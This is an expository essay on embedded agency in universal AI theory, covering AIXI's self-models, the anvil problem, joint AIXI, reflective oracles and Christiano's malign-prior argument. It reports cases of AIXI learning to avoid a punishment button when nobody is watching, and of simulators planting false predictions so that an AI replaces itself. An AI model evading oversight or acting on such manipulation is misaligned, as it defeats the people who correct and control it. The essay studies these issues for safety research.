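The program p can obtain its own complete code and do anything computable with it. One way to build p is to store a template of the program as data and add instructions that insert a copy of the template into itself. These instructions have a fixed length, however long the rest of the program is.

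A computable learner can therefore put its own code into a world model. It usually can't run that copy to the end within the same step, because the copy would have to run a further copy, and so on. The obstacle is running time, which a prior based only on program length does not penalise.

This weakens one premise of the hypothesis that simplicity causes omission, which is that describing the learner takes many extra bits. If the learner's code counts as already known, as it could under the information vantage point of Ebtekar and colleagues, describing the learner adds only a constant number of bits. Otherwise, a model must include the code once. AIXI's definition is also short, a formula of one or two lines, but Kleene's theorem does not apply to AIXI because no program computes what the formula defines.

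### The anvil problem

Critics of AIXI worry more about its interface with the world than about computability. *The Problem with AIXI* (Bensinger, 2014) develops an argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky as a dialogue with an imaginary defender of AIXI. Suppose a computer inside a robot runs AIXI, or something close to it. The robot picks up an anvil and considers dropping it on the computer. AIXI's hypotheses predict which percepts would follow, but none identifies the computer as what makes the predictions. If the robot has learned that dirt on its camera lens blurs the picture, it might even expect a clearer view once the camera is gone.

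Bensinger calls the separation a Cartesian boundary, after Descartes's division between mind and matter. Only percepts and actions cross it. AIXI can learn that a computer in the room controls the robot's arm, but it cannot learn that its own reasoning depends on that computer.

Bensinger argues that even if the hypotheses include death, the simplicity prior favors those that leave it out. For every program that reproduces all the percepts so far and then stops, there is a shorter one that reproduces the same percepts and continues. If the agent has never seen its percepts stop, nothing in the data offsets the longer program's lower prior probability.

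This argument is incomplete in two respects. First, chronological semimeasures can already stop producing output. The recursive definition of expected reward counts a future without percepts as zero, so AIXI avoids such a future if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and seeks one out if they lie between −1 and 0. Second, the agent's survival does count against some hypotheses in which percepts can stop. A hypothesis that gives a 1% chance of stopping at every step loses a factor of about 150 after 500 steps, even if 1% is the true rate. But a hypothesis in which percepts stop only when an anvil lands loses nothing until one does.

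The comparison of lengths also depends on what the rest of the program contains. A program that models the room in detail already has rules for what heavy objects do to cameras, cables and circuit boards. If it applies those rules to the robot, it predicts that the camera signal will end when the anvil lands. To predict that clear pictures will keep arriving, it would need an exception for this camera, which takes extra bits, as with the lamps in ten rooms. A simplicity prior could therefore favour the correct prediction about the camera, if the agent has seen enough of the world for a physical model to be its best hypothesis.

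Another possible remedy is training. Bensinger's imaginary defender suggests that a person could press a punishment button whenever the robot goes near a cliff. Bensinger replies that AIXI would learn to predict the person. It might expect no punishment when nobody was watching or when the person hadn't noticed the danger. It might also accept a small punishment to check whether there was a large reward at the bottom of the cliff.

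Bensinger's alternative is to add bridge hypotheses, which state how an agent's experiences correspond to physical events. The agent would then look for a simple universe that contains it, together with a simple bridge between that universe and its data. Soares calls the general task naturalized induction and lists what a formal version would need: a definition of what it means for an environment to contain a given algorithm, a way to score predictions when the environment can alter the predictor, and a simplicity prior over possible realities. Neither author offers a working formula.

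### The Heating Up game

Soares illustrates the problem with a game in which an agent can lose its reward by thinking too much. The agent faces a box of ten prizes. Action P takes one prize. Action X cracks the box open and takes all ten, but finding out how to perform X requires a very long computation. A thermometer in the box measures heat from the agent. If the agent gets too hot, the box destroys its contents and the reward is 0, whatever the agent does.

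AIXI's hypotheses map actions to percepts. In this game, the same action X could earn 10 or 0, depending on how hot the agent's hardware became while it chose. No function of the actions alone can express that, so Soares concludes that the game does not fit AIXI's framework.

A commenter on *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World Models* (So8res, 2015), a forum post about the paper, asked why heat sensors on the agent's hardware would not solve this. In *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, Wyeth (2025) also finds the example weak. If a practical approximation of AIXI controls which computations its hardware runs, it will learn how they affect the temperature. Otherwise, the game is somewhat unfair, but the agent can still learn to predict that it will heat up.

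The answer depends on where the engineers draw the boundary between the agent and its environment. If they added "keep searching" and "stop searching" to the list of actions and included the temperature in each percept, the game would be an ordinary environment that AIXI's method could learn. But the engineers would have to make that change, since nothing in AIXI's formula turns a hidden computation into an action.

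AIXI specialists reply similarly about damage in general. They argue that, for decision-making, death is no different from an endless blank screen with a fixed low reward, which AIXI's hypotheses include. If a fault swaps the commands for the robot's left and right arms, the result is another environment, in which "left" moves the right arm. AIXI can learn any such fault that follows a computable rule. It might not know that anvils are dangerous before it has relevant experience, but neither would any other learner. Hutter has added that people long believed in an immaterial soul and still mostly avoided destroying themselves.

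### The robot in the radioactive room

Another example, which Wyeth credits to Samuel Alexander, tests both positions. A robot cleans up a nuclear disaster site where some rooms have enough radiation to flip bits in its computer, which makes it misbehave. Wyeth argues that AIXI, in its naive form, would keep going back into these rooms, each time planning to behave properly.

Suppose the robot earns 10 for sealing a valve in one room, loses 100 for opening it by mistake, and earns 0 for staying outside. Radiation turns the command "seal" into "open" on three visits out of ten. Over 20 visits, the robot seals the valve 14 times and opens it 6 times, for an average of −23 per visit. What AIXI learns from this depends on which actions its history contains.

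| Actions in the history | What AIXI learns about the room | Expected reward for another visit |
|---|---|---|
| The commands the robot carried out | "Seal" always earns 10 and "open" always costs 100 | 10 |
| The commands AIXI chose | "Seal" earns 10 seven times in ten and otherwise costs 100 | −23 |

In the first row, AIXI's model of the room is perfect. With a Geiger counter, the robot could also predict the radiation level in every room, and by watching other robots it could learn that radiation makes them fail. None of this changes its plan. The six openings are actions, and AIXI's hypotheses don't have to explain actions. The formula puts a "max" at the moment of decision, so AIXI plans to seal the valve and assumes that it will. Wyeth attributes this to AIXI planning its decisions instead of predicting them.

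In the second row, the specialists' reply succeeds. The radiation is now part of what happens after a command, like the swapped arms, and AIXI learns to stay outside. Wyeth and Hutter designed a variant, hardened AIXI, that uses this kind of history. At every step, it recalculates which actions it would have chosen in the past and attributes any difference between those and the robot's actual actions to the environment. AIXI's usual definition doesn't settle which history to use, because it specifies only what the agent does after actions it chose itself.

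Hardened AIXI also offers a possible answer to the anvil problem. Engineers could use magnets or heat to interfere harmlessly with the robot's computer, briefly changing its commands. The shortest explanation of these episodes would probably use the same physics as the rest of the world model, and that physics implies that a falling anvil would disrupt the commands permanently. In this case, a preference for short programs would help the agent protect its hardware.

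Part of the critique still holds, because hardened AIXI assumes that its choices come from a flawless calculation outside the world, even after it learns that something interferes between those choices and the robot's movements. In a real robot, the recalculation of past choices would run on the same irradiated chip, using percepts stored in the same memory. If radiation altered those percepts, the agent would reconstruct the wrong choices, and none of its hypotheses would represent the error. The critics are right that AIXI cannot represent its own reasoning as a physical process that can go wrong, but it doesn't follow that such an agent can't learn how its hardware behaves or that damage to it is harmful.

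The part that survives, the mistake in the first row of the table, comes from what AIXI's hypotheses take as input and from the "max" in its planning formula, not from the simplicity prior. Any positive weights over the same hypotheses would lead to the same mistake once the agent had enough experience of the room. In the case of the lamp that AIXI never tried to switch on, changing the weights did change the behaviour.

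### Agents that the environment computes

Some researchers, including Meulemans and colleagues, have the agent predict its own actions too, which removes AIXI's special treatment of them. They do this with joint models or imaginary devices called reflective oracles. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) completely removes AIXI's boundary between agent and environment.

An agent can be embedded in its environment in two stages. A space-embedded agent keeps its code and memory inside the environment. At each step, its current program proposes a successor, but the environment determines which program runs next. For example, people in the environment could install an upgrade, or an accident could erase the agent. A separate computer with unlimited computing power still runs the program. A space-time-embedded agent has no separate computer, so the environment performs all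 of its computation.

The resulting definition of the best agent is short:

π* = argmax over π₁ of V(π₁), where π₁ has at most l bits

V(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = Σ over πₜ of ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) · [γₜ · u(π₁…πₜ) + V(π₁…πₜ)]

Here πₜ is the content of the agent's part of the world at step t, ρ is the probability that the environment produces it, u measures how good the history is, and γₜ sets how much each step counts. The formula has no separate actions or percepts. Its only "max" is over the initial program π₁, so whoever writes that program makes the one choice, and the environment determines everything afterwards.

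Orseau and Ring give the example of a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to simple local rules. The agent starts as a small square of cells, part of which is its "heart". It scores 1 for every step in which the heart keeps its pattern. Moving patterns from outside the square may destroy the heart, and the best initial program is the one whose heart is likely to survive longest. The agent may have to detect and dodge these patterns, and it may drift away from where it started.

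In this framework, if radiation in the room flips bits in the robot's program, ρ covers the change in the same way as any other physical event. A program that plans badly because it overlooks the radiation gets a lower score. Orseau and Ring add that the best program may or may not reason about itself, depending on what works in its environment. Full embedding therefore doesn't require a self-model. A program that avoided radioactive rooms by reflex could score as well as one that understood the danger.

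The framework also lacks the kind of general guarantee that makes AIXI attractive. An environment that can read an agent's code can single out that agent. Orseau and Ring note that for every agent, some environment always gives it a reward of 0 and gives every other agent 1, so no agent can eventually do as well as all others in every environment.

Soares objects that the definition requires someone to supply ρ, which already contains our beliefs about the world, so the definition offers little guidance on how an agent should form such beliefs. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, accept that the framework seems to capture every problem of embedding, but doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is useful. Orseau and Ring allow ρ to be a universal prior adjusted for what people already know. People then use a simplicity prior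 to choose the program, but the program need not use one itself.

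## What happens when the learner predicts its own actions too?

AIXI's hypotheses take its actions as input, so they don't have to explain where the actions come from. The obvious fix is to treat the whole record as a single sequence, a₁e₁a₂e₂…, and apply the universal prior to all of it. Each hypothesis is then a program that generates both actions and percepts, and the learner gathers evidence about what kind of agent it is the same way it gathers evidence about its world. Wyeth and Hutter call this agent joint AIXI. Researchers had usually assumed, without proof, that it would fail.

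### Joint AIXI and the echo

Joint AIXI predicts the next percept with the conditional probability

ξ(eₜ | a₁e₁…aₜ) = ξ(a₁e₁…aₜeₜ) / ξ(a₁e₁…aₜ)

where ξ is now the universal prior over joint sequences, and it plans the best actions under these predictions. The weight of a hypothesis depends on how well it has predicted everything so far, including the actions. A hypothesis that gave the agent's latest action a probability of 0.9 gains on one that gave it 0.5 by a factor of 1.8, before the environment has responded at all. In the original AIXI, actions alone never change the weights.

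Joint AIXI therefore follows a form of evidential decision theory, which ranks an action by what one should expect on learning that one has taken it, whereas causal decision theory ranks it by what it would cause.

Wyeth and Hutter consider an environment that is about as simple as possible, where each action is 0 or 1 and the percept is a reward equal to the action. The original AIXI learns this easily, because "the percept copies the action" is one of its shortest hypotheses. But on some infinite sequence of actions, joint AIXI never finishes learning it. At infinitely many steps, it assigns the correct percept a probability below some fixed number less than 1, so the product of these probabilities over the whole run falls to zero.

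The difficulty comes from having to predict the actions. The hypothesis "actions are coin flips, and each percept copies the action" is always right about percepts, but it loses half its weight with every action. A rival that predicts the actions better can overtake it, even if the rival is worse at predicting percepts. A hypothesis that combined the rival's rule for actions with the copying rule for percepts would be expected to win in the end, but it can be missing from the mixture. This is because the mixture includes hypotheses whose probabilities a program can only approach from below. Extracting the rule for actions from such a hypothesis means dividing one of these probabilities by another, and there may be no program that can approach the result from below.

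The failure is milder than it sounds. As with AIXI's own hypotheses, the probabilities of the next percepts may add up to less than 1. Suppose joint AIXI gives 0.70 to the correct percept, 0.01 to the wrong one and 0.29 to the end of the sequence. Dividing the percept probabilities by their total, 0.71, raises the correct one to about 0.99. Wyeth and Hutter show that a version normalised this way does learn the echo, and any other deterministic environment in AIXI's class, whatever actions the agent takes. So when joint AIXI's probability for the correct echo repeatedly drops, almost all of the lost probability goes to the sequence ending, not to a wrong percept. Their result doesn't cover environments with randomness, and Wyeth and Hutter think it unlikely to extend to those.

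They also describe a mixture of the same joint hypotheses that updates the weights only according to how well each hypothesis predicted the percepts. Up to a constant factor, this mixture gives every sequence of percepts at least as much probability as the original AIXI does, so it learns the echo too. The failure comes from using actions as evidence, combined with the missing probability, rather than from merely including hypotheses that generate actions.

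The theorem also leaves open whether the failure would occur in practice. It treats the actions as an adversary's choices, and the bad sequence has to be incomputable. A working agent's actions would come from its own policy, which may never produce such a sequence. Wyeth and Hutter say they do not know whether joint AIXI learns to behave well in reasonable environments.

### Oracles that answer questions about themselves

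They had to assume an adversary because no program can generate exactly what joint AIXI does. Its own behaviour therefore lies outside its hypotheses, so it lacks a grain of truth about the record it is trying to predict.

Adding the missing behaviour to the list of hypotheses does not help. Meulemans and colleagues explain why using two agents that play a repeated game. Each agent has a list of policies that the other might follow, and computes its best reply. Suppose the first agent's reply is missing from the second agent's list. Adding it changes what the second agent expects, which may change the second agent's reply to something missing from the first agent's list. Adding that policy changes the first agent's reply, and so on. The lists therefore have to contain, from the start, the best replies of agents that use those lists.

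A reflective oracle makes such lists possible. An ordinary halting oracle answers questions about ordinary programs, but questions about programs that consult it require a stronger oracle, and so on. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that consult the reflective oracle itself. Each question is whether a given program with access to the oracle outputs 1 with probability greater than p.

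This seems to invite a paradox. Consider a program that asks the oracle whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than one half, and then does the opposite. If the oracle always answers yes, the program always outputs 0, so the answer is wrong. If the oracle always answers no, the program always outputs 1, and the answer is wrong again. The paradox goes away if the oracle can answer at random when the true probability exactly equals the threshold. If it flips a fair coin, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time, so either answer is acceptable.

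According to Meulemans and colleagues, Fallenstein and colleagues proved in 2015 that reflective oracles exist, and Leike and colleagues later showed that some of them are limit computable, like the easiest version of AIXI.

If a program never produces an output, the oracle treats it as if it output 1 with some arbitrary probability. Every hypothesis then gives probabilities that sum to 1, with none reserved for the sequence ending. Programs with access to the oracle can also calculate conditional probabilities to any accuracy, so a new hypothesis can combine the rule for actions from one hypothesis with the rule for percepts from another. The combined hypothesis that joint AIXI might lack in the echo environment is therefore always available.

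A mixture of all programs with access to the oracle is, up to a constant factor, another such program. An agent that uses the oracle to find the action with the highest expected reward, and picks at random between ties, is also such a program. The agent's hypotheses therefore include worlds that contain one or more such agents. This gives it a grain of truth, so its predictions converge to the correct probabilities for the history it actually experiences.

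*Reflective AIXI* is a version of AIXI that still takes its own actions as input but can model environments containing other agents like itself. According to *New Paper on Reflective Oracles & Grain of Truth Problem*, a 2025 announcement of a paper with Hutter, Leike and Taylor, the paper spells out definitions and algorithms that earlier work had left implicit. It also applies reflective oracles to an agent that predicts its own policy.

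The oracle's arbitrary treatment of programs that never produce an output fits slightly awkwardly with Solomonoff induction, because it adds predictions that have nothing to do with simplicity. Meulemans and colleagues offer an alternative, the reflective universal inductor. Its oracle answers queries about the mixture's own predictions, and programs that never produce an output contribute nothing to the mixture. However, all agents using the oracle must share one prior, and they can only approximate ideal planning because each program can query the oracle only a limited number of times before each output.

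### Agents that don't trust themselves

In 2023, Catt and colleagues proposed Self-AIXI, an agent that predicts its own policy. It keeps one mixture over environments, which it updates on percepts, and another over policies, which it updates on actions. The mixture over policies is a limited kind of self-model, which predicts what the agent will do. To choose an action, Self-AIXI calculates the expected reward of taking each possible action now and then behaving as the self-model predicts. Self-AIXI updates the self-model on the actions it chooses this way, so the self-model can learn to predict more of them.

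Wyeth proposes a similar agent with a single mixture. It applies Solomonoff induction to the joint sequence of actions and percepts, using programs with access to a reflective oracle. Like Self-AIXI, it optimises only the current action and predicts the later ones.

Wyeth finds that, with a reflective oracle, a joint model of actions and percepts assigns every history the same probability as two separate models do, up to a constant factor. The joint mixture contains a program that alternates between the two separate models. Conversely, the separate mixture over environments contains the joint model's rule for predicting percepts, and the separate mixture over policies contains its rule for predicting actions. The total log loss of the two approaches therefore differs by at most the number of bits needed to specify these hypotheses, however long the history.

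Self-AIXI can therefore learn that its actions and its environment are connected, while an agent with a joint model can learn that they aren't. But 100 bits is far more evidence than a single decision provides. The two models may give very different predictions early on, or about actions that the agent rarely takes.

An agent that predicts its own later actions does better in the radioactive room. The original AIXI could keep returning because it always planned to seal the valve next time. An agent that plans one step ahead evaluates entering the room by assuming it will then act as its self-model predicts. After the same 20 visits, the self-model predicts that the robot will often open the valve by mistake, so the robot stays outside.

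The same agent may distrust itself when it has no reason to. Wyeth gives an example, "sink or swim", which came from a colleague. An agent on an island is an excellent swimmer and would like to reach another island, but once in the water it could also choose to sink. Suppose staying is worth 5, arriving is worth 10 and drowning is worth 0. The agent jumps only if, based on its self-model, it assigns a probability above one half to swimming afterwards. If the initial probability is lower, it stays on the island and never collects the evidence that would correct the self-model.

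An agent that planned the whole sequence would jump, because it would count on choosing to swim. But it would also count on sealing the valve. Wyeth suspects that this trade-off is inherent. One-step planning also doesn't handle every fault. If something always swaps "left" and "right", the agent keeps selecting the action it wants and getting the other one. Hardened AIXI, which recalculates its past choices, would learn about the swap.

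Wyeth also stated a theorem about how much self-trust is enough. The theorem was that, in a deterministic environment, an agent's policy is nearly optimal if its joint model gives a weight of nearly 1 to the true environment combined with that policy. According to a note added to the post, the proof is broken because the agent can underestimate the value of actions it doesn't take. Wyeth says that a special kind of reflective oracle might repair the proof, but doubts that the theorem is true as stated.

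In the swimmer example, an agent that always stays on the island can be 99.9% certain of its true policy, and its experience fully justifies that certainty. But the policy gives jumping a probability of zero, so the 99.9% has no effect on what the agent predicts it would do in the water if it jumped. That prediction depends entirely on the remaining 0.1%, which may consist of hypotheses in which it sinks.

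Meulemans and colleagues prove a related negative result about agents that plan a fixed number of steps ahead and then rely on a self-model. For any such number, they construct a computable environment and a universal computer for which the agent never converges to the best policy according to its own model, even though it has a grain of truth. The result covers Self-AIXI and refutes its designers' conjecture that convergence would fail only in exotic cases. Agents that plan further and further ahead as time passes avoid the problem.

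### Universes that contain the agent

The most developed theory of agents with joint models is that of Meulemans and colleagues, which they call Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence. Its hypotheses are "universes". A universe λ gives a probability to every history of actions and percepts, and one can split it into two parts:

- λ(aₜ | history) is the agent's policy, π.
- λ(eₜ | history, aₜ) is the environment, ν, which may contain other agents.

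The agent's mixture over universes splits in the same way into a self-model and an environment model. If the mixture has a grain of truth, both converge to the correct probabilities along the history that occurs. An agent that plans infinitely far ahead ignores the self-model when it chooses actions, though its past actions still affect the weights of the universes. Agents with shorter plans use the self-model to predict what they will do after the plan ends.

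In this framework, every hypothesis has to assign probabilities to the learner's actions, but it can avoid describing the learner by treating those actions as noise. Suppose the learner has two possible actions and follows a deterministic policy that takes 1,000 bits to describe. A universe that treats the actions as fair coin flips has a description 1,000 bits shorter, but it loses one bit of predictive accuracy with every action. If the two universes are otherwise alike, the one that contains the policy is ahead after about 1,000 actions, so the simplicity prior delays the self-model but doesn't prevent it.

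This reasoning requires a hypothesis that matches the agent, and the oracle supplies one. It doesn't require a preference for simplicity, because the convergence results hold for any prior that gives every universe in the class some weight, as long as a program can approximate the weights from below. The learner appears in its own model because the model has to predict the learner's actions and the hypotheses are rich enough to do so.

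A simplicity prior does contribute something else, which is a link between the agent and the rest of its world. Self-AIXI starts with independent beliefs about its policy and its environment, so that the weight of a pair is w(π) × w(ν). Meulemans and colleagues measure how far a prior departs from independence by

S(λ) = log₂ [ w(λ) / (w(π) · w(ν)) ]

where w(λ) is the prior weight of the universe that combines π and ν. The average of S over all universes is the mutual information between policy and environment. It is zero if the beliefs are independent and positive otherwise.

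With a simplicity prior, S is roughly the number of bits saved by describing the policy and the environment together:

S(λ) ≈ K(π) + K(ν) − K(λ)

up to a constant. Suppose that the agent's program takes 1,000 bits and that the environment contains another agent with the same program, plus 200 bits of other detail. Described separately, the policy takes 1,000 bits and the environment 1,200. A program for the whole universe needs only one copy of the agent's program and perhaps 20 bits of instructions for using it twice, or 1,220 bits in total. The saving is 980 bits, so this universe starts with about 2^980 times the weight that independent beliefs would give it.

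The full theorem is that S has no upper bound across pairs of policy and environment. It holds for every universal computer and every way of encoding the programs, as long as there are at least two actions and two percepts. If beliefs about the policy and the environment were independent, S would be zero for every pair, so a Solomonoff prior always has positive mutual information between policy and environment.

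The proof uses a family of universes in which the policy and the environment are both built from the same complicated function. Either part's behaviour is enough to recover the function, so neither part has a much shorter description that avoids it. The authors call this family contrived but extend the result to policies and environments that share subroutines, as long as the subroutines can be identified from behaviour. The two could share subroutines because they have a common origin, as with two AI systems built on the same base model, or because they solve similar problems in similar ways.

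The theorem guarantees that the mutual information is positive but sets no minimum for its average. It also concerns beliefs about which universe is real, and different beliefs can produce the same predictions. Meulemans and colleagues point out that some priors with very strong links give exactly the same predictions as independent ones. They prove only that linked beliefs do at least as well on average as their independent counterpart when universes are weighted by the linked prior. This fits Wyeth's finding about joint and separate models. A separate model of the environment can include a hypothesis that uses the agent's past actions to predict what similar agents will do.

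### The twin prisoner's dilemma

The clearest case in which the link changes an agent's behaviour is a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. Both players choose at the same time, and neither can influence the other. The rewards to the agent are:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| The agent cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| The agent defects | 3 | 1 |

Defecting earns 1 more than cooperating whatever the other player does, so causal decision theory and standard game theory recommend defection. But an exact copy in the same situation makes the same choice. An agent that treats its action as evidence of the copy's action compares only the two outcomes in which the choices match. It cooperates because mutual cooperation earns it 2 and mutual defection earns it 1.

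Meulemans and colleagues also analyse agents that aren't told they are playing a copy. Each agent gives probability α to the hypothesis that the other is identical. Otherwise, the other's policy is an independent draw from the same prior. Let c be the probability that an unrelated player would cooperate this round. The expected rewards for the round are

cooperate: 2 · [α + (1 − α)c]

defect: α + (1 − α)(1 + 2c)

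The difference is 2α − 1, whatever the value of c. The agent cooperates once it thinks the other player is more likely than not to be a copy.

The agents play repeatedly but care only about the reward of the current round. Suppose that α starts at 0.1. To fill in the remaining numbers, suppose also that 5% of unrelated policies always defect, and that the share of the other policies that have defected in every round so far halves each time. Two real copies would then play as follows:

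| Rounds of mutual defection so far | Probability that the other is a copy | Choice in the next round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | Defect |
| 1 | 0.175 | Defect |
| 2 | 0.279 | Defect |
| 3 | 0.397 | Defect |
| 4 | 0.504 | Cooperate |

Every matching move supports the copy hypothesis, because an unrelated player might have done something else. Both agents cooperate from the fifth round on. If α starts below about 0.048, they defect forever, because the evidence can never rule out an unrelated player that always defects.

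The outcome depends on the prior. Meulemans and colleagues argue that Occam's razor supports a large α, because a universe with two identical agents has about half the description length of one with two different agents of similar complexity. This compares individual universes, but there are far more universes with two different agents, and their combined weight can be comparable to that of all the universes with copies. "Run the same program twice" and "run two programs" are both short instructions, and the choice of universal computer can shift the balance between them by several bits. A simplicity prior guarantees that α is above zero, but not that it is above one half or even 0.048.

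### Evidence about an effect and belief in one

The agent can cooperate without believing that its choice affects the other player. In each universe it considers for this game, the players act independently, given what has already happened. Their actions are connected only because the agent is uncertain which universe it is in, and its own action is evidence about that. Meulemans and colleagues call this dependence informational rather than causal.

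But an agent with a false causal belief can behave in the same way. In another of their examples, the agent's hypotheses take its action as input, as AIXI's do. One hypothesis is an environment that copies the agent's action and presents it as the other player's move. If this hypothesis has the same initial probability α, the agent switches to cooperation under the same condition as before. It cooperates because it falsely believes that this causes the other player to cooperate. Two copies always make matching moves, so their history contains no evidence against the belief.

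An intervention would separate the two hypotheses. Suppose a technician changes one agent's move from "cooperate" to "defect" after both agents have chosen. The other agent's move stays the same, whereas in the copying environment it would change. An agent with a joint model could predict this correctly by updating the weights of its universes only on percepts, in line with Ortega and colleagues' rule that an agent's own actions are not evidence. Meulemans and colleagues define this calculation but base their agents on ordinary conditional probabilities. They do this partly because conditional probabilities allow cooperation, and partly because current foundation models estimate them and don't easily allow interventions.

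Even that calculation works only if the correlation comes from uncertainty between universes. If a common cause operates inside a single universe, the definition of a universe cannot represent it. For example, the two causal stories about the lamp and the timetable give the same probability to every history, so in this framework they are the same universe, and their weights add together. No prior over such universes can give one story more weight than the other, however strongly it favours simplicity.

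Experience does not always correct mistakes about untried actions either. Meulemans and colleagues prove that when agents have to learn their rewards as well as the behaviour of others, any set of deterministic policies can be stable in any environment. There are always beliefs under which each agent's policy looks best to it and which its experience never contradicts. For example, an agent may believe that any departure from its routine would be catastrophic. Its self-model then predicts its actions correctly at every step, but its model of what other actions would do may be badly wrong.

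## What does the malign prior argument show about missing self-models?

A theory of physics does not by itself predict what a particular camera will record. To become a hypothesis for Solomonoff induction, it needs one of Bensinger's bridge hypotheses, which must pick out the camera from the rest of the universe and translate its physical state into data. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI safety theorist, explained to Filan (2022), in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, that a theory of quantum fields may be short and elegant, but the translation from fields to pixels is extremely complex. Under a simplicity prior, every bit of that translation makes the whole hypothesis less probable.

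In a 2016 blog post, Paul Christiano argued that the universal prior is malign, partly because it does not assume that the learner is part of the world. He meant that when someone relies on the prior for an important decision, much of its weight may belong to programs containing reasoning beings who chose the program's output to influence that decision. The missing assumption is the best explanation of why this might work, though the idea sounds far-fetched and several people who take it seriously doubt that it matters for real AI systems.

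### Programs with people in them

Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, illustrates the argument with the task of predicting what a person will type next. One program simulates the person and the room. Another simulates the whole universe from its beginning and picks out the typing. A third simulates a different universe, whose inhabitants are simulating ours, and outputs what they write down. Since the prior doesn't penalize running time, the program for the whole universe may be shorter than the one for the room, because the universe started in a simpler state. The program for the other universe could be shorter still.

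Xu compares this to a programming language that makes programmers type every letter of every command ten times. The shortest way to write almost anything in it is to call the one command that runs ordinary Python, and write the rest in Python. If the awkward language had safety features that Python lacks, nearly all the shortest programs would bypass them.

The rest of the argument concerns what the inhabitants of a simple universe might do. Very simple rules, such as those of the cellular automaton Game of Life, can produce rich behaviour, perhaps including intelligent life. Such beings could discover that a short program generates their universe, work out which places in it a short program would be likely to read its output from, and take control of those places. If they wanted influence elsewhere, they would write out the data that some learner in another universe is receiving. The program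 would then predict the learner's data correctly and keep its weight, and at a decisive moment the beings would write something else.

Kosoy's example of the harm is a false prediction that something terrible will happen unless an AI system replaces itself with a different program. By the time the prediction fails, the system has already replaced itself. If the learner chooses actions, the prediction may never fail, because the learner never finds out what would have happened if it had refused.

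Xu argues that a program that predicts well and then switches to lying need not be longer than one that simply predicts well. The switch can happen without separate instructions for it, because it follows from the beings' plans, and those follow from the laws and starting conditions that the program already contains.

Xu also estimates program lengths. The rules of the Game of Life take about 4 bytes, a starting pattern 8 and a rule for reading the output 2, so specifying a universe with intelligent life might take between 10 and 1,000 bytes. Singling out one important decision based on the universal prior would take around a million. The first estimate is optimistic, since 8 bytes can describe only an eight-by-eight grid of cells, and nobody has shown that any pattern on such a grid leads to life. The second applies to every program that predicts the data, whether or not it contains simulators.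 To compare programs with and without simulators, we need to know which parts of their length they share.

### Which bits decide

Wei Dai, in a reply that Wyeth (2025) quotes in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, considers a case in which the simulators' universe has the same laws as ours. The two programs then have lengths

real planet: K(P) + K(S | P) + K(pointer to the planet | P, S)

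simulation: K(P) + K(S′ | P) + K(pointer to the simulation | P, S′)

where P stands for the laws, S and S′ for the two sets of starting conditions, and K(S | P) for the length of the shortest description of S once P is known. The simulators and their machines have no terms of their own, because they arise when the program runs the laws forward. The two totals are similar, so a simulation of the planet starts with roughly the same weight as the planet.

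Wei Dai adds that an advanced civilisation could run a trillion simulations at once, which together would far outweigh the original. Wyeth denies that this multiplies the weight by a trillion, because the weights of all the pointers into one universe add up to at most 1. If the simulators put their first simulation in a place that takes 20 bits to describe, the pointer to it has a weight of 2^(−20), so adding more simulations can multiply the total by at most about a million.

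When the laws differ, the simulated hypothesis has to specify two universes. The bit counts below are invented, only to illustrate how the terms compare.

| What the program has to specify | Real planet | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Laws and starting conditions of the simulators' universe | – | 60 |
| Where the simulators write their output | – | 20 |
| That they choose to do this at all | – | 15 |
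| When they stop predicting correctly | – | 10 |
| Laws and starting conditions of our universe | 500 | 500 |
| That the data go to a predictor facing an important decision | 150 | 0 |
| Which of these predictors | 200 | 200 |
| Total | 850 | 805 |

With these figures, the simulation starts with 2^45 (about 35 trillion) times the weight of the real planet. The figures of 500 and 200 cancel if the simulators choose their targets in proportion to the weights the universal prior gives them. The decisive figure is the 150 bits that a program describing our universe needs to distinguish a predictor's sensors from the inside of a star or a cloud of dust. The simulators don't have to make this distinction, because they have no interest in influencing dust. If it took only 80 bits, the real planet would be ahead by 25 bits, or about 34 million to one.

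The 150 stands for a saving of −log₂ Z bits, where Z is the share of the universal prior's weight that belongs to data that predictors use for important decisions. Xu guesses that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses a version of the prior that suits the simulators, and that one decision in a thousand is important. Together these guesses account for 30 to 40 bits of the saving, not counting the bits needed to distinguish a predictor from dust. Kosoy's illustration assumes a saving of 100 bits, but nobody has a way to calculate the true figure.

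### The assumption the prior lacks

Wyeth used to reject the argument, on the grounds that reasoning with the universal prior is correct. If the prior assigns weight to the possibility that simulators will interfere, then so should we, and this is not an attack. Wyeth also thought that simulators would gain nothing on the pointer, since they too have to specify our planet. Conversations at an agent foundations conference at Carnegie Mellon University, especially with Sam Eisenstat, changed Wyeth's mind on both points.

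People know that anything that makes inferences about our universe is a physical part of it, so they assume their data arrive at some system capable of inference. Solomonoff induction doesn't assume this, because its hypotheses are programs that output data, and nothing in them refers to whoever receives the data. A program that reads its output from a robot's camera gets no more weight than an equally long program that reads it from the middle of a star. The hypothesis that we live on a real planet therefore loses prior weight for specifying that the data reach a system capable of inference, which an embedded reasoner would assume with almost no penalty. Hypotheses in which simulators target decision makers avoid this loss.

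In the invented figures, giving the learner this assumption would remove 150 bits from the first column and none from the second. The real planet would then take 700 bits and the simulation 805, so the real planet would start with 2^105 times the weight of the simulation. An embedded reasoner could still wonder whether it was in a simulation, since a simulated predictor is also a predictor. But it would have no reason to prefer the simulation as an explanation of why its data reach a predictor.

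Wyeth compares the malign prior argument to one that might persuade a mind–body dualist to believe in God. It seems unlikely to the dualist that they would be a thinking being and not a rock, so perhaps a thinking being made the universe and took an interest in their existence. Wyeth shortens this to "I think, therefore God exists." The step seems compelling only to someone who finds it surprising to be a thinking being.

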